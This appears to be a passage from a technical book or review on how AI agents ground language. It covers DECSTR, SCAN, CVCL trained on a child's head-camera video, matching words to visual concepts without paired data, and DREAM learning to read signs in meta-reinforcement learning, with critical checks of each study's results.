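In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) tried the same order of learning with an agent that acts. Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue block. It describes each arrangement of the blocks by nine yes-or-no facts, three for whether each pair of blocks is close together and six for whether one given block is above another. These allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, of which 35 are physically possible.

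In the first stage, DECSTR receives no sentences. It chooses an arrangement it has reached before as its goal, tries to reach it again, and earns a reward if all the facts match. To decide what to practise, it sorts the known arrangements into five groups by when it first discovered them. It then picks group i with a probability proportional to

(1 − Cᵢ) × |LPᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is its recent success rate on the group and LPᵢ is how much that rate has changed. A group where success has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while one where it has risen from 0.90 to 0.95 gets only 0.0025. The agent therefore concentrates on goals that it is getting better at but has not yet mastered. It eventually learned to reach all 35 arrangements.

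DECSTR had some nonverbal help. After an initial period, a scripted partner started some episodes with blocks already stacked or with a block in the gripper, and DECSTR did significantly worse without this.

In the second stage, the partner described one change in each of 5,000 episodes, using 102 sentences such as "get red above green". From these descriptions, a second network learned to take the current arrangement and a sentence and generate an arrangement that satisfies the sentence. The policy from the first stage then pursues that arrangement as its goal. The policy never receives the sentence, so words can affect the arm only through the goal. This rules out the kind of shortcut found in π0.5, where a word can directly trigger a memorised movement.

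DECSTR carried out 89% of single instructions on the first attempt. When it failed, it could generate a different goal for the same sentence, which raised its success rate to 99% within five attempts. It could also follow combinations of instructions, because each instruction corresponds to a set of goals. "And" selects the goals that two sets share, "or" merges the sets, and "not" selects all the known goals outside a set. DECSTR succeeded on 74% of these combinations on the first attempt and 94% within five. Agents that learned "not" from examples had much more trouble with new words, but DECSTR didn't have to learn it because its designers had programmed in all three operations.

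### Checking the comparisons

Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that received the sentences directly and earned a reward for obeying them. This agent succeeded 76% of the time, and extra attempts did not help. It could always move blocks together or apart but consistently failed to stack them.

This looks like good evidence for learning skills before words, but the two agents had very different amounts of training. The paper gives 14,000 episodes for the agent with direct instructions and 1,238,000 for DECSTR to reach 95% success in its first stage, and doesn't explain the difference. If both figures are right, the direct agent had about 1% as much practice. After 120,000 episodes, not all of DECSTR's training runs had discovered every arrangement. The partner also started setting out ready-made stacks only after about 240,000 episodes, so on the same schedule the direct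 agent would never have had this help. The 14,000 figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, we can't tell from the comparison whether the direct agent failed at stacking because of how it received language or because it stopped training too soon.

In a second comparison, the researchers kept the two stages but replaced the nine facts with coordinates, so that a goal was an exact position for each block. This agent mastered the 35 arrangements faster than DECSTR, after 708,000 episodes. It then did poorly at learning language. The measure here is precision, the share of generated goals that satisfy the sentence. For familiar sentences it was 0.66, and for sentences left out of training it fell to zero. DECSTR's precision on the new sentences was at least 0.90. (A companion paper, *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020), swaps the figures for precision and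 for the share of valid goals found, but both are at least 0.90.)

A likely reason is that "put green on top of red" doesn't specify where on the table the stack should be. The sentence changes the values of a few of the nine facts, but in coordinates it corresponds to countless combinations of positions, and the generator has to learn what they have in common from 5,000 examples. The test used only two new sentences, "put green on top of red" and "put blue far from red", so the drop to zero doesn't establish how well coordinates would work with new sentences in general.

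### What the designers supplied

DECSTR's designers wrote the programs that decide when two blocks are close and when one is above another, so the agent did not form the concepts that its words refer to. They justify this by noting that infants show an understanding of both relations early on. The agent learned through practice which arrangements are possible and how to reach them, which is valuable, but this can't show that experience produces the right concepts.

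Once the concepts were learned, little remained to be learned from the descriptions. Nine facts can each change in two directions, so each sentence describes one of 18 changes, a choice that takes about 4.2 bits to specify. If an episode changes three facts, its description must refer to one of those three changes, and another episode with the same sentence will usually narrow the choice further. The 5,000 episodes provided about 49 per sentence, which is ample for matching sentences to changes, though the generator also had to learn which arrangements are possible.

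By contrast, SCAN found most of its factors in pictures, but it only generates and describes pictures, so nothing it learned had to be useful for action. Both systems also relied on explicit language supervision to learn words. SCAN learned from 1,330 pairs of pictures and symbols, and DECSTR learned from descriptions much like those IMAGINE received while learning to act. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, which several of DECSTR's developers co-wrote, rates DECSTR's language learning as preliminary.

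### Why pictures alone can't settle which factors are right

The first stage of SCAN also has a theoretical problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled data alone.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a world has two independent factors, object colour c and background b, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

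u = (c + b)/√2 and v = (c − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent, with the same mean and standard deviation. Anyone who knows u and v can work out c and b, so a suitable decoder can draw exactly the same pictures from either pair. No collection of pictures, however large, is evidence for one pair over the other. But if only the object's colour changes, u and v both change.

This would stop SCAN from learning "red" properly. In the three earlier pictures, c is 1 and b is −1, 0 and 1, so u is 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and v is 1.41, 0.71 and 0. Because both units vary, SCAN would give each a standard deviation of about 0.6. It treats each unit separately, so it would not capture that their sum is constant. When it generated "red" objects, their colours would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 instead of 0.1.

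Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this beyond normal distributions. Two or more independent factors can always be mixed in infinitely many ways that keep the distribution the same but make every unit depend on every factor. This resembles Quine's "gavagai" problem, because the evidence fits more than one way of dividing up the world.

The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice, as Locatello and colleagues stress. The real world may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem implies that disentanglement requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, in both the method and the data. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), repeats this conclusion.

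SCAN is a good example of such a bias. Its training pictures had no labels, but the choice of image format brought in human knowledge about colour. Higgins and colleagues found it hard to disentangle colours in ordinary images, which store amounts of red, green and blue, so they converted the images to hue, saturation and brightness. This format is closer to how people think about colour, and using it solved most of the problem. The β-VAE still sometimes reconstructed red floors as magenta, because hue is circular and a single unit represents it on a straight line, which puts the neighbouring colours red and magenta at opposite ends.

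Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models were. Method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had worked best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time. So someone who uses a β-VAE on a new kind of scene may get a good representation but cannot tell without some labels or a person inspecting it.

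Locatello and colleagues' last finding bears most directly on the proposal that good concepts let an agent learn words from few examples. They trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and compared accuracy with 100 labelled examples to accuracy with 10,000. Classifiers did not reliably need fewer examples when the representations were more disentangled. The researchers add that it is unclear whether earlier successes, including SCAN, were due to disentanglement.

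This result may be compatible with SCAN's drop from 0.79 to 0.42 or lower with entangled vision, although the two seem to conflict. SCAN can express a meaning only as a range for each unit, so it depends on each unit having a meaning of its own. A classifier that can combine units may work nearly as well with u and v as with c and b. Changing β also changes how much information the units keep, which separately affects SCAN's accuracy. However, Locatello and colleagues warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so a benefit might still appear with better-disentangled ones.

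They suggest three sources of extra structure: interaction with the world, knowledge of which examples belong together, and the order of events in time. An embodied agent has access to all three. If it swaps a red ball for a blue one against the same wall, c changes and b does not, while u and v both change. A method that prefers as few units as possible to change would then choose c and b. This preference is still a bias, because it assumes that actions usually change one thing at a time, but it is reasonable for an agent that picks things up and puts them down.

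### What a network can learn from one child's view

SCAN and DECSTR both worked in tidy artificial worlds, whereas *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a head-mounted camera worn by a child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their model, CVCL, learned from 61 hours of video containing about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours.

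CVCL also learns in two stages. A vision network first trains on the child's video without any words. The researchers then freeze nearly all of it and train a language network to match utterances to frames. If vᵢ is the vector for a frame and uᵢ the vector for the utterance that came with it, the loss over a batch of N pairs is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)],

averaged with a second term that matches utterances to frames in the same way. The number τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss falls when a frame is more similar to its own utterance than to the others in the batch. No one labels objects, but the pairing of speech with video is paired data.

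In the test, the model received a word such as "ball" and chose among four frames, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the model and several variants on 22 words.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video first, then paired speech (CVCL) | 61.6% |
| Paired speech only, with vision trained from scratch | 58.3% |
| Paired speech, with random and frozen vision | 38.0% |
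| Speech paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| Video first, then 1% of the available labels | 65.9% |
| Video first, then all the labels | 81.6% |

The low score with random vision shows that learning words depends on good visual features. But the second row suggests that these features don't have to be learned first. A network that learned to see and learned words at the same time scored only about three points lower than one that learned to see first.

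The rows with labels suggest that the difficulty lies in learning from natural speech. With thousands of clean labels, the same frozen vision network supported 81.6% accuracy, so it already contained the information about these objects. Speech was less effective than labels because parents often talk about things that are out of view. Vong and colleagues estimate that one label was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

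CVCL's knowledge was also closely tied to the child's surroundings. Its accuracy over 64 words was 34.7% on pictures of single objects against a white background. It scored above chance on most of the words, but often only slightly.

### Concepts without words

If concepts can come before words, the vision network should recognise things that no one in the recordings named. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for such concepts in CVCL. They compared each neuron's responses to images with CLIP's scores for how well each of 30,427 words matched the same images, then named the neuron after the best-fitting word. One neuron was named "rug", a word missing from the speech CVCL was trained on. They tested this neuron by showing the network four pictures and checking whether the neuron responded most strongly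 to the rug.

This worked 76.8% of the time for words outside CVCL's vocabulary and 79.5% of the time for words inside it. CVCL's own language network reached only 36.2% on the same kind of test for words inside the vocabulary. A comparison network trained on the same child's video without speech scored 78.0% and 77.5% respectively, so speech had added almost nothing to these visual concepts.

One reason for caution is that the method can test only concepts for which it finds a neuron, at most 31 categories for CVCL in the classification tests. It also found matching names for about 28% of the test categories in a network with random weights, compared with slightly under half for CVCL, so some of the names must be accidental. The researchers also used part of the same picture collection both to name the neurons and to test them.

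The experiment supports the claim that a network can form a concept of a rug without exposure to the word. It does not show that attaching the word would take little training, because the names came from CLIP, which had already learned them from hundreds of millions of captions.

The comparison network was trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Larger networks of this kind have better visual features, but these don't necessarily make naming easy. Wu and colleagues' language model received its photographs through DINOv2, which had trained on a much larger collection of pictures, yet the language model was still poor at naming objects. Its task was harder than CVCL's, though, because it had to choose a word from its whole vocabulary, while CVCL had to choose one of four pictures.

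One child's recordings might also have been unusually easy or hard to learn from. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake repeated the work with three children, using automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video. They trained a separate vision network on each child's video before adding words. Models for all three children learned to match words to objects. The choice of language network made only a modest difference, and results varied more between children than between language networks. This fits the view that the link between speech and scene matters more than the network's details.

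Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, try to make that link easier to find. A single frame may not contain the thing a parent is talking about, or may show it among many others. Their method, BabyMind, picks out possible objects in the video and tracks each one for a short period around the utterance. It then matches the utterance to the whole group, so only one object has to fit. The preference for objects is built in, like the hue format in SCAN, and the method still needs speech that occurs near the right scene.

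All these models learn by watching. The recordings include what the child saw while picking up a ball or pushing a chair, but not the movements the child intended or made. A model trained on them therefore can't use the child's actions to work out which parts of a scene change independently, although Locatello and colleagues recommend interaction as one source of structure.

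## Matching words to concepts without any paired examples

Recordings of a child's day still pair words with things, because utterances and scenes occur at about the same time. SCAN's few labels and next-word prediction on a mixed stream also depend on such pairings. Suppose instead that a learner has a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, but no record of which text belongs with which photograph.

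The learner could still notice that "cat" and "dog" occur in similar sentences, while "plane" occurs in different ones. It could also notice that two of its visual concepts are alike and a third is different. If the relations among the words are similar enough to the relations among the concepts, the learner can use them to work out which word goes with which concept. This is the strongest form of the claim that an agent could learn words without language supervision, since the learner never receives a word paired with what it refers to.

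### Three words and three concepts

The method starts with two tables of distances, one between each pair of words and the other between each pair of concepts. (Some researchers use similarities instead.) Suppose "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, "dog" and "plane" are 2 apart, and "cat" and "plane" are 2.5 apart. The learner also has three unnamed visual concepts, A, B and C, where A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.5 apart.

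A match π assigns each word i to a concept π(i). If Y holds the distances between words and X those between concepts, the cost of a match is

D(π) = Σ (X_π(i)π(j) − Y_ij)²,

summed over all pairs of words. Three words allow six matches:

| "cat" | "dog" | "plane" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 0 |
| B | A | C | 0.5 |
| C | B | A | 2 |
| B | C | A | 3.5 |
| C | A | B | 3.5 |
| A | C | B | 4.5 |

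Only one match has zero error, so the distances are enough to identify it. The second-best match gets the plane right but swaps the cat and the dog, and a little noise can give it the lowest error. If the learner measures the distance from B to C as 2.4 and from A to C as 2.2, the correct match has an error of 0.25 and the one with the swap only 0.05.

If all three distances are equal on both sides, all six matches fit perfectly. Measuring the distances more precisely would not help, because they don't indicate which match is right.

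### Why more words make the problem easier

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested whether real words and concepts have patterns distinctive enough to be matched without paired examples. They built three systems of concepts, one each from web text, about nine million images and about two million ten-second audio clips. In each system, the GloVe algorithm gave similar vectors to items that tend to occur with the same other items. Forks and spoons, for example, might appear in many of the same photographs and sentences.

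To score a match, Roads and Love listed the similarities between all pairs of concepts in each system and computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares their rank order. They call this score the alignment correlation. They then sampled up to 10,000 matches at each level of accuracy, from nearly all wrong to nearly all right, and checked whether more accurate matches scored higher.

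Accuracy and score were barely related with 10 concepts, but their correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. This may be because larger sets provide more evidence for each bit of information needed to choose a match. N concepts have N(N − 1)/2 distances between them, and choosing one of the N! possible matches takes log₂(N!) bits. Ten concepts therefore have 45 distances to settle about 22 bits, while 300 have 44,850 distances to settle about 2,040 bits, or about ten times as many distances per bit. The distances are not independent of one another, so these counts overstate the evidence, but the evidence still grows faster than the number of bits needed.

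Adding audio as a third kind of experience, alongside text and images, also helped. Roads and Love measured alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong match scores higher than the correct one and 0 if every wrong match does. With audio, strength rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for 10 concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 for 59 concepts. Small sets of words that children learn early were also easier to align than random sets of the same size.

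These results show that the correct match scores well, but Roads and Love already knew that match and left the search to future work. A strength below 1 means that some wrong match scores higher than the correct one, so even a perfect search for the highest score would make mistakes. Many of these mistakes might be mild, because swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups.

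A more serious problem is that the image system learned from labels that people or programs had attached to each image, not from pixels, so the scenes were already divided into nameable things. Roads and Love therefore repeated the analysis with a network trained on unlabelled images, and report that alignment strength was still relatively high.

### Searching for the match

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) carried out this search in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for several sentences about the class. They then looked for the match that gave the lowest value of essentially the formula above.

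Matching words to concepts without paired examples is a quadratic assignment problem, for which no fast general method is known. Ten classes can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all. In the ten-class tests, most combinations of models did better than the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of pictures and 100% on another.

A nearly optimal search was not enough to match the classes correctly. In one ten-class comparison, three approximate methods got between 18.5% and 38% of the classes right, even though two of them reduced the objective being minimized to less than a third of its value for a random match. Methods that always found the minimum got every class right. The researchers' own method could find a provably optimal match for up to 40 classes, but its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes,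 so doubling that number makes it take about 32 times as long.

Schnaus and colleagues also report accurate matches for many sets of up to about 40 classes. However, they used the true pairing to choose classes whose distances agreed well across vision and language. The results show that such sets exist, but a learner without the true pairing could not have selected them this way. On larger sets, the best vision models were usually CLIP, which had learned from captions, and DeiT, which had learned from class labels. DINOv2, which had learned from neither, declined more sharply on one of the two collections. Part of the agreement between vision and language may therefore come from earlier language supervision.

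In a further test that used fewer human labels, a program sorted unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten class names. With DINOv2, it put 51.1% of the pictures in the right class using one language model and 37.3% using another. The program still had help, because it started with the number of classes and a list of exactly the right names.

### Whether large models come to agree

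*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. It suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, matching words to concepts without paired examples should become easier as models improve.

For each image in a captioned set, their main measure finds the image's k nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's k nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counts how many the two lists share. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and k = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated this with much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million.

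The ten nearest of 1,024 items are roughly the closest 1%, so they may share little more than a broad category. Among 15 million items, a photograph of a car may have neighbours that show cars in the same pose, while its caption's neighbours mention the same make of car. The overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models' representations match on coarse categories but not on fine detail. They also found that the improvement in this match with stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

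Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that networks with longer vectors or more layers can get higher similarity scores by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, a measure based on all the distances between items no longer rose systematically with model size, but the overlap in nearest neighbours still did. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

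However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the trend, because it is applied to the best score among many pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall pattern converges. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality. Matching words to concepts doesn't depend on that claim, but it does require the patterns to agree in enough detail to tell a cat from a dog, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for agreement on broad categories.

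### Translating between whole collections

Newer methods match individual texts or images instead of class averages. They look for a map from one model's vectors to another's, which can then translate items that were not in either collection.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method called vec2vec to translate vectors between pairs of text models without paired examples. One network translates the vectors, while another is trained to distinguish the translations from real vectors in the target space. Additional losses penalize changes to a vector after it is translated there and back, and changes in the distances between vectors. For many pairs of models, the correct vector among 8,192 candidates was the closest to the translated one more than 90% of the time. Translation to and from CLIP's text vectors was much less reliable.

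Both sides of that test were text. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoWarP, which matches images with text. It first sorts the images and the captions into 30 clusters each and matches the clusters by their pattern of similarities. From this rough start, it alternates between pairing images with the captions that currently fit best and finding the rotation that brings those pairs closest together. No image in the training set had its own caption in the text collection.

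Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this with ConsensusAlign, which pools several models for images and several for text. Seven versions of vision models process the same photographs and three language models process the same captions, so the vectors that different models produce for the same photograph or the same caption can be grouped. ConsensusAlign combines these vectors before searching for the map between images and text. This resembles an experiment by Roads and Love in which combining several noisy image systems made up for much of the noise in each.

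The table shows tests by Yin and colleagues on 21 combinations of vision and language models, with five training runs each. The first column gives the average share of captions that ranked above an image's true caption, where chance is 50%. A run counts as a failure if this share exceeds 5%. The last column gives the average accuracy in naming images across ten datasets.

| Method | Captions ranked above the true one | Failed runs | Images named correctly |
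|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 47.8% | 105 of 105 | 3.2% |
| GeoWarP | 14.6% | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 1.0% | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Map fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.4% | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

ConsensusAlign came fairly close to the performance of the map that was given all the correct pairs. But most images still got the wrong name, and a rank in the top 1% can leave about ten captions in every thousand ahead of the right one.

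*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, arguing that a handful of pairs is necessary. It reports that three methods using no pairs did little better than chance at finding the right caption. This result may be compatible with the more optimistic ones. One of the three methods was a version of GeoWarP's alternating procedure, which Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues found to depend heavily on a good starting point. Finding the exact caption is also a harder test than ranking it near the top.

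Better search would not solve every case. ConsensusAlign did no better than chance at matching radiology images or molecules to text, and in both cases the wrong map scored higher than one fitted to true pairs. The photographs in the main tests were easier to match because people had written the captions to describe what such photographs show. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues note that much web text does not describe visual scenes. Abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" may have no visual counterpart.

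A learner without paired examples also needs a way to tell whether its map is good. Yin and colleagues checked whether maps fitted to other models chose the same matches. This check distinguished good maps from bad ones better than the score did, but the cutoff that worked for one collection did not work for another.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things are like. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure, because a relation, in the logician's sense, is just a list of which things go together. If we call the "distances" between any three coins 1, 2 and 2.5, the coins have the same structure as "cat", "dog" and "plane".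 So if we know only that some relation among things has this structure, we know only how many things there are, as Russell conceded.

One reply is that only some relations count. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1984, against a related argument by Hilary Putnam, that some properties and relations are more natural than others and so better candidates for what our words refer to. The matching methods avoid the trivial version of Newman's objection in a similar way. They use the distances that a particular network computes from photographs, which may or may not fit the words, rather than accepting any relation among visual concepts that fits. But this means the match depends not only on structure but also on the network's contact with photographs and the designers' assumption that distance between images corresponds to distance between words.

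Another reply is that observation determines what some words refer to, so structure only has to settle the rest. Here, that means giving the learner a few pairs, so it can no longer be said to learn without any. But a few pairs can help a great deal. In image classification, GeoWarP with 20 pairs did at least as well as five of seven other methods with 1,000.

Quine's puzzle remains even with the relation fixed. Undetached rabbit parts resemble undetached hare parts much as rabbits resemble hares, so a good match between the patterns can't show whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar problem, known to philosophers as the disjunction problem, about the evidence for convergence. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, measuring how similarly two networks respond cannot settle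 whether it represents horses or horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. The paper suggests that explaining what a representation is about may require looking at how a system uses the representation in a task.

### What an acting agent would add

The systems in these studies retrieve captions, name images or generate pictures. None of them is an agent that follows instructions using words it learned this way.

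The picture generator suggests a way to build such an agent. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues trained it only on images, to draw a picture from a DINOv2 vector. When GeoWarP turned captions into DINOv2 vectors, the generator drew roughly the right kind of scene, but often without the fine details. An agent that had learned to reach goals given as DINOv2 vectors could receive captions through the same map. The agent would need to be more precise than the generator, because it fails if it fetches the wrong cup, while a picture with the wrong cup may still look reasonable.

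The worlds researchers usually train agents in could also make the matching harder. DECSTR's table holds three blocks that differ only in colour. Swapping any two colours in every possible arrangement leaves the set of arrangements unchanged, so all six ways of assigning the three colour words fit it equally well. Random rooms like those of Hermann and colleagues cause a related problem. If every object is equally likely to appear with every other, co-occurrence contains no pattern to match, and a learner would have to rely on how the objects look and behave.

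## Language learned as a by-product of other tasks

None of the systems that match words to concepts without paired examples can act on the words. A less demanding approach is to put true and useful text in the agent's world and reward the agent for a task other than reading. The agent may then learn to read because reading helps it do the task, as a traveller may learn the local word for "exit" without taking lessons.

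Liu and colleagues used this approach to train the agent that looks for a blue office and can read or ignore a sign. They took the idea from children, who gradually replace crying with phrases such as "I'm hungry" because words are a better way to get food.

### A sign that the agent doesn't have to read

Liu and colleagues wanted an environment that met four criteria:

1. It contains language.
2. Understanding the language helps the agent.
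3. The agent can solve the task without understanding the language.
4. The agent receives the language in raw form, such as a picture of a sign, instead of ready-made symbols for words.

The second criterion rules out a sign whose text never changes. Before the agent has found the office, it cannot know what such a sign means, and afterwards the sign contains nothing new. The office's location therefore has to vary between buildings, and the sign has to change with it.

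The researchers used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes. Each building is a task with two episodes. In the first, the agent explores, and its rewards don't count. In the second, it loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 when it enters the blue office. An agent that spends the first episode opening every door can therefore score as well as one that reads the sign.

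The main version is a 2D grid with 12 rooms along two hallways. The agent sees the squares in front of it, and it sees a picture of the sign when it stands on one particular square. Some signs give the office's location directly, as in "the second office in the third row". Others give it relative to another room, as in "right of the office right of the first office in the second row". A 3D version has four rooms, and the agent has to open a door to see the sign.

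### Why reading pays, and why it is hard to start

Suppose the blue office is equally likely to be in any of the 12 rooms. Finding out which one takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and the sign provides all of them in one visit. The first door that the agent opens provides, on average,

−(1/12) log₂(1/12) − (11/12) log₂(11/12) ≈ 0.41 bits,

because eleven times out of twelve it only rules out one room. An agent that tries one door after another has to open six or seven on average.

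But an agent that can't read gains nothing from the sign, so it has no reason to visit it, and without visiting it the agent can't learn to read. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. In their example, a robot cook in a new kitchen benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook with them unless it can find them.

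Many methods train exploration on the rewards that follow in later episodes, which can make the problem worse. If the agent visits the sign early in training and then fails to find the office, the low reward discourages it from visiting the sign again.

### How DREAM separates exploring from acting

The 2020 paper's algorithm, DREAM, avoids the problem by training two policies on different objectives. It relies on an identity number μ for each training building. An encoder turns this number into a code z, and the task policy, which controls the second episode, receives z instead of anything the agent found by exploring. Through reward, it can learn that one building's code means going to the top left room and another's means going to the bottom right, even while the agent is still bad at exploring. The encoder and the task policy train to maximise

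E[V(z; μ)] − λ I(z; μ),

where V is the task policy's return, λ is a weight, and the mutual information I(z; μ) measures how much z reveals about which building this is. The second term encourages z to keep the location of the blue office and drop everything else, such as the colours of the other rooms.

The exploration policy learns to make its episode, written τ, as informative as possible about z. It maximises

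I(τ; z) = H(z) − H(z | τ),

which is how much the episode reduces uncertainty about z. To measure this, a decoder q estimates z from what the agent has seen so far, and each step earns the reward

r_t = log q(z | τ_t+1) − log q(z | τ_t) − c,

where τ_t is the episode up to step t and c is a small charge for taking a step.

In practice z is a list of numbers, but the reward is easier to follow if z names one of the 12 rooms. When the sign comes into view, a decoder that can read it raises the probability it assigns to the correct room from 1/12 to nearly 1, which earns the agent about 3.6 bits. Opening a wrong room's door raises that probability only from 1/12 to 1/11, which earns 0.13 bits.

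The decoder can start learning to read before the exploration policy learns to visit the sign. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random and sometimes comes across the sign. The decoder must then predict the building's z from an episode that includes a picture of the sign. As its predictions improve, visiting the sign earns more exploration reward. The identity number is useless in a new building, so the task policy uses the decoder's estimate of z instead.

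### How well the agent reads

In the grid building, the agent learned to visit the sign and then walk to the blue office, and it earned nearly the highest possible score. Liu and colleagues found that in the episodes that fell short, the agent had still gone to the right office but had wasted a few steps, for example by trying to open a door before reaching it. The agent had gone to the sign instead of searching the rooms, so it must have got the office's location from the sign.

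To test whether the agent could interpret new descriptions, the researchers removed every sign containing "3rd office in the 2nd row" from training. The agent could still interpret these signs, including longer ones such as "left of and above the 3rd office in the 2nd row". This suggests that it had learned the meanings of "3rd office" and "2nd row" separately, although the evidence comes from a single held-out phrase.

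The agent did worse when signs had a new number of relative steps. It was trained on signs with zero, one or three steps and tested on signs with two. It chose the correct office about 37% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and chose either the correct office or a neighbouring one 80% of the time. If the rooms form a three-by-four grid, guessing would give about 32% on this looser measure. The near misses suggest that the agent understood part of the sign, because an agent that follows only one of the two steps will usually end up next to the correct office.

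In another test, the researchers doubled the distances between offices. The agent had trained in this stretched building with maps but never with text, yet it followed the text signs to the correct office nearly every time. It therefore can't have memorised one fixed route for each sentence. It had learned the new routes from the maps and could use them when it read about the same locations.

Finally, Liu and colleagues trained a probe to recover the words on the sign from the agent's internal representation. On signs the probe had not trained on, its perplexity was 1.1, compared with 4.65 when it used a network with random weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so the probe usually gave the correct next word a high probability. The researchers conclude that the agent reads individual words instead of relying on an accidental clue such as sentence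 length. A probe can't show that the agent uses every word it represents, but the test with the held-out phrase supports the same conclusion.

DREAM also learned to read the sign in the 3D building, and usually entered the correct office afterwards. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues had reported a simpler case in 2020, in which the agent had to collect an object of the colour named on a sign ("blue", "red" or "green"). Because there were only three signs, the agent had to do little more than tell three pictures apart.

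### When the agent doesn't learn to read

Liu and colleagues replaced the text with maps to find out what reading depends on. Each map showed the building from above, redrawn in the style of a book cover. The redrawing changed the colours, so each map also had a legend. DREAM learned to use these maps, including ones in styles it had not seen before.

The agent looked at the map when it trained on ten or more buildings, but when it trained on five, it opened a few doors instead. Each room has one of six colours, so opening one or two well-chosen doors can be enough to tell five familiar buildings apart, and the agent has already learned where the blue office is in each. This shortcut fails in a new building, but it works throughout training, like the shortcuts of the robot models that ignore their instructions.

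Reducing the number of map styles made the agent worse at using new styles but didn't stop it from looking at the map. Adding layers to the policy network made learning about 8% more efficient, which the researchers attribute to the accompanying extra tuning.

The choice of algorithm mattered too. RL², VariBAD and IMPORT each train a single policy for both episodes, and none of them learned to use the map. They checked only some of the offices, so they often entered the wrong one. IMPORT also uses the identity numbers of the training buildings, so access to these numbers isn't enough for an agent to learn to read.

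This comparison may overstate DREAM's advantage. Liu and colleagues gave its task policy demonstrations of the shortest path to the blue office, but don't say whether the other algorithms received them. They also kept the settings from the 2020 paper without tuning them for the new task, and ran each algorithm only three times. All these agents had recurrent networks, whereas meta-reinforcement learning now more often uses Transformers, according to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). A Transformer can directly access an earlier picture of a map, but it is an open question whether it would learn to read from reward alone.

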